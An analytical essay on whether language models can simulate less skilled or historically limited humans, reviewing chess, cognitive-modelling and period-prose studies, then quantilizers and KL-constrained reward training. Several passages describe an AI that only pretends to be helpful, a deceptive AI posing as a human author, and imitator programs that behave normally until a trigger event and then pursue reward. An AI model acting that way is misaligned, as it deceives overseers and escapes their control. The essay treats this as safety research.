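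The paper concludes from these results that asking a model to simulate a human expert would not produce superhuman behaviour, because the model would also simulate human imperfections. This conclusion matches the ability limit almost word for word. The evidence supports the weaker claim that two models could display less ability when asked, but did so unreliably. The test is also one of the best known in psychology, so the training data probably included both the stories and descriptions of how children of each age respond. There is no comparable record of the typical mistakes an expert makes while working on an unsolved problem.

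### Simulated crowds that know too much

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai reported a related failure. They had models play the participants in four classic experiments. In three, including one on whether people accept an unfair split of money, the simulated participants behaved much as real ones had. The fourth, a wisdom-of-crowds study, asked for numerical estimates, and some of the newer models gave answers far too accurate for human participants. The researchers called this hyper-accuracy distortion.

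Few people know that aluminium melts at 660 °C, for instance, so a real crowd's guesses would range over hundreds of degrees. If 100 simulated people all answer 660, every one of them is too skilled. An accurate simulation has to match the spread of answers as well as the average, because a crowd whose guesses average 660 may consist entirely of people who don't know the melting point.

According to Milička and colleagues, Aher's team attributed the distortion to training on human ratings, which the older models that didn't show it had not received. GPT-4's performance when simulating a toddler fits this explanation, but GPT-4 was also a stronger model than GPT-3.5, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from that of greater ability.

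### Chess at a stated rating

Chess programs provide the best evidence that a model can reproduce limited skill. Online players have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose, and websites keep records of millions of their games. A model can therefore learn from the real moves of players at a known level. The simulations of weak students in the exam study were not based on comparable data.

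For *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues trained nine versions of a chess program called Maia, each on games between human players in a different rating band, from about 1100 to about 1900. In positions from real games, Maia's first choice matched the human's move 46 to 52 per cent of the time, depending on the version and the players. Each version was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. Conventional chess engines matched human moves less often, and weakening an engine did not make it a good model of weak players.

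A matching rate of 52 per cent is better than it sounds, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so no program could match them all. Moves are compared position by position, so the rate also shows that many of the program's errors fall where people make theirs, which an average score could not show.

Maia's playing strength matches its target less closely. Its developers warn that each version is stronger than the players it learned from, because it plays the move that a typical player at that level would choose. Like a majority vote among beginners, this filters out many individual mistakes. In some settings, a program trained this way can outplay everyone in its training games.

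The original Maia models were not playing below their own ability, since each learned mainly from players at one level. Later programs are more like language models in this respect. Maia-2, from 2024, is a single model that takes the players' ratings as an input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues took a similar approach with Allie, described in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Allie learned from games across the whole range of skill, so the same model has to play both strong and weak chess.

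Allie's strength differed from that of its online opponents, who were rated from 1000 to 2600, by an average of 49 rating points. A player who is 49 points stronger than the opponent can expect to score about 57 per cent. Allie achieved this with a search procedure that looked further ahead in positions where a human would think for longer. It matched its opponents' ratings less closely without the search.

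Allie's rating input works like the date tags that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, since it gives the model reliable information about who produced each example. Chess is a favourable case because ratings measure skill directly, every game contains dozens of decisions, and players don't imitate weaker ones the way novelists write letters in the voice of a physicist. Scientific papers come with no such rating for each author, and what counts as skill varies from problem to problem.

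### Centaur and the limits of human memory

Psychology experiments also record what people do, including their errors. Marcel Binz's research group created Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on data from 160 such experiments. Centaur predicted participants' responses better than existing models of human thought in 159 of the experiments. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the work, told Zimmer (2025) that it was the first model able to do all these kinds of tasks just as a human subject would.

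Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur had human limits. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, *Science*). People commonly manage about seven. Bowers also found that a prompt could make Centaur respond in one millisecond in a reaction-time test.

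The digit result is a clear case of a simulation that is too skilled. A language model can refer back to everything in its context window, the stretch of text it works from, so the first digit is as available as the last. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly notes that Centaur lacks the limits of human working memory, which holds about three or four items at once when people can't rehearse or group them. Items in Centaur also don't fade or interfere with one another. Fine-tuning on people's choices had not given the model these limits.

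The reaction time is weaker evidence. Centaur writes reaction times as text, so it can write "1 millisecond" as easily as any other number, and its training data contained no person who could respond that fast. Bowers's group argues in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model behaves implausibly under simple experimental changes and absurd instructions because it lacks the most basic constraints of human thought. Failures under absurd instructions matter less to someone who only wants to simulate an ordinary person, but failures on lists of more than seven digits still matter because ordinary people are given such lists too.

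Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found the opposite failure. Their tests distinguish two easily confused uses of Centaur. It can predict a participant's next choice after seeing all of that participant's earlier choices, or it can take part in the experiment itself, so that each choice follows from its own earlier ones. Most of its published successes were in predicting participants' next choices.

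A program can predict a player's choices accurately and still play very differently from that player. For example, a player in a 100-round game might choose option A until round 55, notice that B now gives better rewards, and choose B from then on. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice would be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same program played the game itself, it would repeat its first choice in every round.

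Researchers tested Centaur on a game with two options, one of which paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and swapped the odds after round 50. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model. But when the models played the game themselves, Centaur adapted to the swap less well. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random.

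In this game, Centaur had to predict choices generated by a simple mathematical model of learning, so this part of the study, unlike the other two, doesn't compare Centaur with people directly. In the first of those two, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a model built for such tasks, but it did not show this pattern when it made its own choices.

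The last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not among Centaur's training tasks. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes stick with the old rule or lose track of the right one. Centaur made both kinds of error much more often than people did, so its poor performance was not humanlike.

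Majority voting can't explain these results, because Namazova and colleagues sampled the models' choices in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The results also show why a good score on human data doesn't establish an ability limit. For the Berlin physicist's letter, such a score would measure how well the model predicts each next word of a real letter, but the model has to write the whole letter, continuing from its own sentences after the opening.

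One experiment provides some evidence that Centaur can reproduce human limits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that the model made its own choices in the two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options come next. Some people plan ahead using what they have learned about how the steps connect, others mostly repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated participants were spread across these strategies in much the same proportions as real ones. On that measure, the model was correctly limited, because it used the poorer strategy about as often as people do.

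Binz and his coauthors do not seem to have answered the memory tests in detail. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for feedback on using and evaluating Centaur. A later study attributed Centaur's success to memorized patterns. Live Science asked Binz and his coauthors about this for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication.

### Whether larger models do better

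In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, the larger model was better at judging what students find hard in all five pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same generation. The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.35 for Qwen2.5, for example, and from 0.31 to 0.40 between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-5, however, did worse than GPT-4.1 despite being newer and scoring higher on the exams. Overall, the results are more favourable to size than the paper's conclusion that making models larger doesn't reliably improve these judgments.

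Judging difficulty is only part of simulating a weak student, however. On the exams themselves, better models scored higher in every role. When playing a weak student, Llama 2 13B averaged 47 per cent and GPT-5 averaged 95 per cent. Llama 2 13B may look more like a struggling student, but it scored almost the same without a role, so its mistakes reflect its own ability and do not show whether it can imitate someone else's.

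Research on reading provides more evidence that greater ability can make models less like people. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, so a model that predicts as people do should assign low probabilities to those words. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) shows that models' probabilities matched reading times more closely as models got better at predicting the next word, until about 2022. Further improvement has since made the match worse, because models now predict text much better than readers do.

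One reason models predict words better than human readers do is how much they retain from training. By age 12, an English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", such a model predicts "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. Models predict proper names like this one better than readers do, and the gap is wider for larger models. The other reason is that models have better memory for the text itself. A person reading a long Russian novel forgets minor characters, whereas a model can still access every name.

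The reading studies show that human limits don't appear on their own as models improve, and that a simulation then has to bridge a wider gap between model and human. They don't show that a larger model would fail if asked to simulate someone who has never heard of Tupelo, because these models were asked only to predict the text. A model that predicted text perfectly should predict "Tupelo", because it is the next word.

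Oh and Linzen recommend building models with more human-like memory. Limiting the training data may also help, since models trained on less text match human reading times better. Similarly, some extra training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how experts in those fields read, but too much made them worse, apparently because the models then knew more than the experts.

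## Whether results from chat assistants carry over to predictive models

Defenders of the safety proposals can object that in most of the tests described so far, researchers told chat assistants to pretend, and the assistants did it badly. In the proposals of Hubinger and colleagues, a user instead gives a predictive model evidence that a text is genuine, and the model predicts the rest. If GPT-4o plays an ignorant forecaster poorly, that may reveal little about a base model continuing a real page from 1900.

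### Being told to ignore and being shown a page

An instruction to use only information from before 1900 makes sense only if the reader has later information, so nobody would have given it to a physicist in 1900. For a base model, the instruction is therefore evidence that whoever answers has heard of Einstein and is trying not to mention him. People who try not to use what they know often fail, as the students who priced company earnings did. So even a perfect predictor would leak under this instruction, because it would be predicting a person who leaks.

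Now suppose the user supplies the text of a scanned journal page from November 1900, including the running head, page number, end of one article and opening lines of the next. Most documents that contain such a page really are from 1900, so the most probable author is someone who has never heard of general relativity. The model still assigns some probability to later imitators, but it doesn't have to predict an author who is withholding knowledge.

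A prompt can include a date and still be an instruction rather than an observation. For example, people type "Assume today is 17 November 1900" into language models, and physicists in 1900 had no reason to write it.

Marks and colleagues give an example of why the difference matters. A base model has learned to simulate Alice, who is informed up to 2025, and Bob, who is informed only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both would give the same denial. The knowledge limit works only if the model simulates Bob, because Alice's forecasts about 2024 would still be too accurate. In the forecasting tests, assistants told to ignore later events also made forecasts that were too accurate.

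Nearly all of those tests gave an instruction to a post-trained model, so they can't show whether the instruction or the post-training caused the leakage. Replacing the instruction with a page of text doesn't fully separate the two, because post-training teaches a model to treat whatever the user types as a request. The assistant may take a page from 1900 as a request to write in an old-fashioned style.

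### Whether feedback training is a form of conditioning

How well the test results apply to predictive models also depends on what post-training does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Hubinger and colleagues describe the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that the trained model is still a predictive model, now restricted to a particular kind of text, rather than something else, such as an agent pursuing reward. They consider this plausible but uncertain.

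If the hypothesis is true, an assistant and its base model predict authors in the same way, so a general weakness in that ability, such as poor handling of dates, would affect both. Leakage caused by the particular text the assistant is restricted to would not carry over to the base model.

The hypothesis has some mathematical support from work by Korbak and colleagues. Developers often penalize a model during RLHF for moving away from the base model. If $p_0$ is the base model's distribution, $r(x)$ the reward for text $x$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

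$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward plays the part of the evidence.

But the evidence here is raters' approval, and raters may approve of things the Berlin physicist couldn't have written. Suppose 1 per cent of the base model's letters explain Mercury's orbit by curved spacetime, and raters who like correct physics give those letters 3 points more than the rest. With $\beta=1$, the odds of such a letter rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and its share rises from 1 to 17 per cent. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.5$, the share becomes 80 per cent. If the raters instead took 3 points off for anachronisms, the share at $\beta=1$ would fall to about 0.05 per cent. So feedback training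 could be conditioning in exactly the hypothesis's sense and still make leakage much worse or much better.

Developers may not know which condition they have imposed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both a very helpful AI and one that is only pretending to be helpful.

They describe two ways the hypothesis could be false. A base model must predict people who plan, so it contains something that can plan. Feedback training might keep that part and discard the rest, because the model no longer has to predict everybody. Alternatively, the condition that earns high reward may be so complicated that training finds an agent with a simple goal more easily. A prompt avoids this second problem because the user states the condition and the model doesn't have to store it. Mixing ordinary prediction training into the feedback training might help with the first problem.

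The formula also implies that if two texts earn the same reward, training should leave their relative probabilities unchanged. In practice, feedback training narrows the range of what a model writes, even among equally good answers. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this narrowing departs from the ideal result and may indicate other differences.

Their list of open problems includes a more direct test, which is to look for a prompt that gets the base model to do whatever a feedback-trained model does. The prompt could be ordinary words or a "soft prompt", a string of numbers that researchers tune directly. If no prompt worked, the training would have done something other than select from what the base model could already predict. They also suggest checking how easily further training can restore the original predictions.

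Alignment researchers have discussed another test, which fills the prompt with examples of the model doing a task badly. A predictor should infer that it is predicting someone incompetent and continue to do badly, whereas an agent trying to do well should ignore the examples. This would also test the ability limit if the examples were a weak student's real answers, which are better evidence of weakness than a description of the student. In the conversations with simulated children, replacing the stated age with real transcripts came close to this test, but GPT-4 was still too accurate.

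### The Assistant outside its own lines

By 2026, Anthropic's researchers had evidence on both sides of this question. Marks and colleagues model assistants as predicted characters. Their model is close to a strict view in which fine-tuning is only conditioning and each training example is evidence about who is writing, but they find that view somewhat too strong.

One finding is encouraging for attempts to set a date through evidence. After training on archaic bird names, a model may also answer, without being told to ignore later states, that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. One explanation is that the old names are evidence that the writer lives in the nineteenth century, and the number of states follows from that. However, one outdated answer doesn't show that the rest of the model's later knowledge has stopped influencing it.

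The evidence against the strict view comes from a coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem about dice if the coin lands heads, and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

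They repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks, swapping which task was assigned to heads. The post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50 per cent. The base model was well calibrated here, meaning its probabilities matched how often each outcome happens, and post-training damaged that calibration.

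The words after "it came up" belong to the user, so the Assistant's preferences had influenced a prediction of somebody else's text. One explanation from Marks and colleagues is that post-training makes the Assistant's traits more prominent in everything the model writes. If so, being well informed might be one of those traits, and it would affect how an assistant writes the physicist's letter. This supports the defence, because a base model has no such character to influence its text. But the experiment measured a preference, not knowledge, so it is a guess that knowledge would carry over in the same way.

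Post-trained models still keep much of the original predictor. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programmer's notebook file. Marks and colleagues also cite a comparison in which fewer than 1 per cent of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model. They expect much more post-training to make assistants less like their base models, but they did not notice the account of assistants as characters becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

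### Real period prose as a prompt

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave the assistant GPT-4o both an instruction and an observation. They told it that it would be continuing a passage from a book published in, for example, 1913, and then supplied a real paragraph from the book. In another version, they gave it 20 examples. All the books were published from 1905 to 1914.

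Their first judge was a smaller language model they trained to estimate when a text was published. They compared its estimates for the continuations with its estimates for genuine passages, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, and the judge most often dated its continuations to the twenty-first century. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. A version of GPT-4o mini the researchers fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages and their continuations scored 0.002.

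Twenty genuine examples should give a predictive model much stronger evidence of the period than one, but GPT-4o did no better with 20 than with one. So replacing the instruction with real text won't necessarily fix the problem in an assistant. Fine-tuning worked far better, and as Hubinger and colleagues point out, it can give a model much more evidence than fits in a prompt.

The automatic judge probably relied on coarse features of style, so the researchers also used human experts. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, which many people then blamed on a fungus and doctors now attribute to poor nutrition. For each passage they wrote a question that the passage could answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these pairs and tested it only on questions held out from its training.

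Three experts judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48 per cent of answers from ordinary GPT-4o mini, 64 per cent from GPT-4o and 80 per cent from the fine-tuned model. The experts found the task difficult and agreed with each other only 79 per cent of the time. In a second test, other experts tried to pick the genuine passage from a set that also included the three models' answers. They chose the genuine passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and GPT-4o mini's 4 per cent.

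Some of the failures looked like Alice trying to pass for Bob. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of the answers contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that something was not yet known in 1914. That statement could easily come from an assistant following an instruction, but not from a writer in 1914.

### Base models on questions about the past

The same group, with others, has since tested base models too, in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of its context, such as a history of Indian education published in 1922 by a nationalist physician. The models had to fill gaps in passages, write short passages or answer questions that tested knowledge and inference.

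For open-weight models, the researchers could compare the probability each model assigned to the genuine answer with the probabilities it assigned to three to seven wrong or anachronistic ones, without having the model write an answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the genuine answer was the most probable. Talkie-1930 is a period model trained on text from before 1930. The other two base models in the table were trained mainly on modern text.

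| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 13B, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie-1930 13B, instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Talkie web 13B, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, base | 12.6 | 8.0 | 37.1 |

Guessing would give roughly 12 to 25 per cent on most questions. The Qwen base model scored lower than that on writing passages, because it tended to assign modern wording a higher probability than what people of the time had written. This counts against the idea that a base model predicts text from the right period as soon as it is given the date and the author. Fine-tuning helped again, raising a smaller Qwen model's score on gaps from 8.6 to 36.2 per cent.

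The result still falls short of the test that the proposals need. These base models received a sentence describing a book instead of a page from it, which is closer to an instruction. Modern language models also wrote many of the wrong answers, which may lead modern models to assign those answers especially high probability. On long answers, the scores mostly reflect style, while the knowledge limit concerns what the author knew.

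Talkie-1930 is a rare case in which matched versions of a model, with and without instruction tuning, can be compared. When Underwood and colleagues measured probabilities, tuning lowered the model's score on knowledge and inference from 44.0 to 25.1 per cent. When the models wrote their own answers, tuning raised the score for written passages from 12.6 to 32.9 out of 100 and cut the average error in the apparent date of the prose from 30 years to 13. So post-training can make a model's probabilities worse while making its writing fit a requested date more closely. However, Talkie-1930's developers meant to keep text from after 1930 out of its training data, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether post-training makes leakage worse in a model that has learned from modern text.

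Among modern assistants, the newest were far better at matching a period. GPT-4o's prose sounded 79 years too recent on average, while prose from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was off by four years. Scores for written passages rose from 26.0 to 71.4, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. The failure of prompting in 2025 therefore doesn't carry over to the assistants of 2026, at least in style. They also use the context they are given. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong description for each question, its score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

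What remains is often caricature, such as characters who say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, or women who are too pious. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their own anachronisms rather than from models kept ignorant. In support of this, reasoning models that had written poor answers rejected them in 71 to 84 per cent of cases when shown the genuine one.

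Deliberately removing anachronisms would be good for a history lesson but would not establish a knowledge limit, because a model has to use its later knowledge to do it, as an editor does. *Chronologic* includes 62 questions that test whether models decline to answer when the information did not exist yet, but it has no forecasting questions about matters that were unresolved at the time. A model could therefore score perfectly and still have implicit leakage.

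### The comparison that would settle it

No published study appears to have given the same cutoff test to a base model and to its post-trained version. *TEMPO* (2026), which trains models to respect a cutoff date, reports results for a "Base" condition, but "Base" there means the model before that extra training, prompted with an instruction about the date.

A direct test would use old forecasting questions and vary the prompt and the model separately. The base and chat versions of a model would each receive every question twice, once with an instruction to ignore later events and once in a realistic dated document, such as a newspaper column in which a forecaster lists the odds. If forecasts were too accurate in every case except when the base model received the document, the defence would be right. If they were too accurate in that case too, the problem would lie in prediction itself.

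The test would need care because base models are often bad at answering in the required form. The Talkie-1930 base model scored 1.5 out of 100 on filling gaps when it wrote freely. A model that forecasts badly on every question shows little difference between outcomes it has seen and outcomes it hasn't, so testers could wrongly conclude that it doesn't know the ones it has seen. Reading the probabilities directly from the model would avoid part of this problem.

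Until someone runs such a test, there are reasons to expect either result. A base model may well leak less, because it has had no training that rewards correct answers and has no Assistant persona whose knowledge could enter the text. But ordinary prediction training penalizes rare leaks only weakly, and in the experiments that pushed a base model's internal state towards earlier eras, its text still contained people and ideas from later ones. The defence shows that the failures of assistants do not refute the proposals, but it provides no evidence that a base model stays within the limit, which a developer who relies on the limit for safety needs.

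The defence also covers a method that few people could use on the strongest systems. The most capable models of 2026 have had extensive post-training, and their developers generally don't release the base versions. An outside user who wants a simulated physicist from one of them has to ask an assistant. Leaving out the chat formatting may restore some of the base model's predictive behaviour, but the coin experiment suggests that the Assistant can still influence the output. The developers have both versions and could run the comparison.

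## What small leaks become under repeated sampling, selection and reward training

Suppose someone ran the missing comparison and found that a base model continuing real documents leaked in only 1 per cent of its outputs. That rate might satisfy a person who wants one letter from the Berlin physicist. But developers draw thousands of outputs, keep the ones that score best and train the model further on the scores, and any of these steps can make a rare leak common.

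### Rare events

How much a 1 per cent leak rate matters depends on what the leaked outputs contain. Take something people almost never write, such as a working design for a dangerous virus, and suppose it appears in one human document in a billion. Suppose also that leaked outputs, which can draw on everything the model has read, contain such a design one time in 1,000. With $H$ for the human distribution and $B$ for the leaked one, as before, the model's rate for this event $E$ is

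$$M(E)=(1-\varepsilon)H(E)+\varepsilon B(E)=0.99\times10^{-9}+0.01\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-5}$$

or one output in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the human rate. Nearly all the designs come from the leak. To get the model's rate down to twice the human rate, developers would have to cut the leak rate to one in a million.

A 1 per cent leak rate barely changes the training loss, and the KL divergence in the other direction, $KL(M\,\|\,H)$, can also stay tiny. If the model differed from people only in how often it produced the design, this divergence would be about 0.00008 nats. Even if the divergence were guaranteed to stay below 0.01 nats, a model could still produce the design once in about 1,260 outputs, 800,000 times as often as people do.

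Both divergences are averages, and a huge ratio on a tiny set of texts can disappear in an average. Protection against rare events takes a limit on the ratio itself:

$$M(x)\le c\,H(x)\quad\text{for every text }x$$

Summing this over all the texts that contain a design gives $M(E)\le c\,H(E)$. With $c=2$, the model would write the design at most twice in a billion outputs. This limit is far stricter than a limit on an average, because a model breaks it, whatever the value of $c$, if it gives any probability to a text that no human author could write.

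Checking this by sampling is also impractical. A tester would need about 300,000 outputs with no designs among them to be 95 per cent confident that the model's rate is below one in 100,000, and about three billion to be equally confident that it is below one in a billion. Measuring the human rate would also take billions of human documents.

### Many samples, and the best of many

If each output leaks independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one leak among $n$ outputs is

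$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each output independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 63 per cent for 100 outputs and over 99.99 per cent for 1,000. At the same rate, the tree of 1,111 simulated people in the imitative amplification example would contain about 11 who leaked.

Leaks may not be independent. If 1 per cent of prompts always produced a leak and the others never did, a user who drew 100 outputs from one prompt would still have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing a leak. Real models probably lie between this case and full independence, so a tester needs many different prompts as well as many samples from each.

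A user who reads all 100 outputs may be able to discard the bad one. The danger is greater when a grader (a person or a program) scores the outputs and the user sees only the top one. If the grader always scores leaked answers highest, the user receives one whenever the batch contains one, so the same formula gives the chance that the user receives a leak.

| Outputs per batch | Leak rate 1% | Leak rate 0.01% |
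|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Graders may prefer leaked answers simply because they are often better. If a grader scores simulated forecasters of 1900 against what happened later, the forecasts that drew on later knowledge will usually win. A grader who judges whether the physicist's letter makes sense of Mercury's orbit will favour a letter that draws on later physics, even if it presents that knowledge as a hunch.

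Screening out anachronisms first removes only explicit leakage. Suppose half of the leaked letters mention a later discovery and the other half show better judgment than the simulated writer would have. After a careful editor removes the first kind from a batch of 100, there is still a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the second kind remains. If one does, a grader who rewards good judgment will choose it.

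Picking the best of $n$ outputs can raise a particular text's probability by at most a factor of $n$, because the text can win only if it is among the $n$ draws. Limiting the ratio in this way protects against rare events. If people wrote the virus design once in a billion documents and the model matched them exactly, the best of 100 outputs would contain it at most once in ten million times. If the leaky model produces it once in 100,000 outputs, the same limit allows one in 1,000.

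### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this kind of limit into a design for a cautious AI system. She worried that a system which always takes the highest-scoring action will exploit whatever its designers forgot to include in the score. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a system that maximizes its stock market winnings has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Her design, the quantilizer, instead ranks the available actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of a base distribution $\gamma$, such as the actions a human would be likely to take.

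For example, with $q=0.1$ it picks from the top tenth of what a human might do. Each action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as before and every other action becomes impossible, apart from ties at the boundary. If $c(a)\ge0$ is the hidden cost of action $a$, meaning harm that the score leaves out, it follows that

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected cost is at most 10 times that of imitating the human when $q$ is 0.1, and at most 100 times when $q$ is 0.01. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are.

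Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm earns a higher expected score. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains why a good guarantee has to limit how much more likely a strategy makes any action than the human would. If one action becomes much more likely, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. According to the essay, the guarantee allows for actions with unlimited hidden harm, but it requires that the human's own actions do only limited hidden harm on average. The reasoning is that people who write a scoring rule may forget possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. If hidden benefits can be unlimited too, the guarantee fails and only plain imitation is safe, because picking high-scoring actions might discard rare ones whose great benefits had balanced great harms.

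The designers still need a base distribution, and nobody can write down the probability of everything a human might do. A natural substitute, according to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is a language model trained on human text and prompted with a good person's description of how they will do the task. The quantilizer then draws many outputs and returns the best. The formula for the cost is still true, but $\gamma$ is now the leaky model $M$, so the limit becomes

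$$\frac1q\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\,C_H+\varepsilon\,C_B\Big]$$

where $C_H$ and $C_B$ are the average hidden costs of human and leaked outputs. Suppose $C_H$ is 1, $C_B$ is 1,000 and the leak rate is 1 per cent. With $q=0.01$, a quantilizer based on real humans would cost at most 100 on average. If leaked outputs also score highest, they make up the whole of the model's top 1 per cent, and the quantilizer based on the model will cost 1,000. More generally, the share of leaked outputs rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/q$, and reaches 100 per cent when $q$ is no larger than the leak rate.

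*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same problem for the author's identity. A lower $q$ selects for less likely authors. At first these may be more capable biologists than any now alive, or the same biologist on the best day of their life. As $q$ falls further, the model may produce a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. The gain is also small, because selecting from 100 samples provides only $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of selection. The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximize a score, and that an unsafe base distribution is a bigger problem than the loss of safety from filtering.

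Repeated use weakens the guarantee further, a known problem that MIRI also reports. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps makes each choice at most ten times as likely, but it can make a particular sequence of ten choices $10^{10}$ times as likely. The limit therefore gives almost no protection against harm that comes from the sequence as a whole.

### The price of leaking every time

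Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure as a grader, but it changes the model itself. Developers commonly restrain it with a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model, so the question is how large this divergence is for a model that leaks in every output. Since $M(x)\ge\varepsilon B(x)$ for every text,

$$KL(B\,\|\,M)=\sum_x B(x)\ln\frac{B(x)}{M(x)}\le\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

If a model leaks in 1 per cent of letters, training can make it leak in every letter with a KL divergence from the original model of at most 4.6 nats. That is for the whole letter, so it averages less than 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. If training subtracts $\beta$ points of reward per nat, leaking every time gives a higher net reward than the original leak rate once leaked letters earn about $4.6\beta$ points more than the others.

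Making leaks rarer only slowly increases what reward training has to overcome, which is 13.8 nats at a leak rate of one in a million and 20.7 nats at one in a billion. Cutting leakage by a factor of 10,000 would do a great deal for users who sample from the model directly, but would add only 9.2 nats for reward training to overcome.

Getting a hundred letters to leak would take up to 460 nats in total if each leaked independently. But once the model is writing a long document as a historical novelist, further anachronisms add little to the total, so reward training only has to produce the switch to that author.

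### An imitator that cannot rule things out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider a trusted person, a model trained to imitate that person, and an agent trained to earn reward while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence. Developers want the agent to stay close to the person, but staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee this, even when the imitator is close to the person. If the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator and the agent both press it 0.5 per cent of the time, the imitator's training loss is only 0.005 nats too high and the agent is zero nats from the imitator, yet the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

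Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which weighs every computer program that could be predicting the person. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes the person's behavior. Adding a clause to any program that predicts the person well can produce one that behaves identically until some event $E$ that has never happened before, such as the first message dated 2031, and pursues reward from then on. Until $E$ happens, the two programs fit the data equally well, so the altered one keeps its share of the weight, which is $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's, where $\Delta$ is the length of the extra code in bits.

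When $E$ does happen, the agent can follow the altered programs. Apart from a change of units, the theorem limits the cost of doing so to

$$KL(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\lesssim d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's behaviour, $\xi$ is the imitator, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something. $U$ is the reward rule, $d$ is a small constant for general-purpose code, and $v$ is the reward level the agent aims for, which is multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The right-hand side is the length of the extra code. If that length were 100 bits, the imitator would give the reward-seeking programs about one part in $10^{30}$ of its weight. Sampling would almost never turn one up, but reward training could switch to them with a divergence from the imitator of only about 69 nats.

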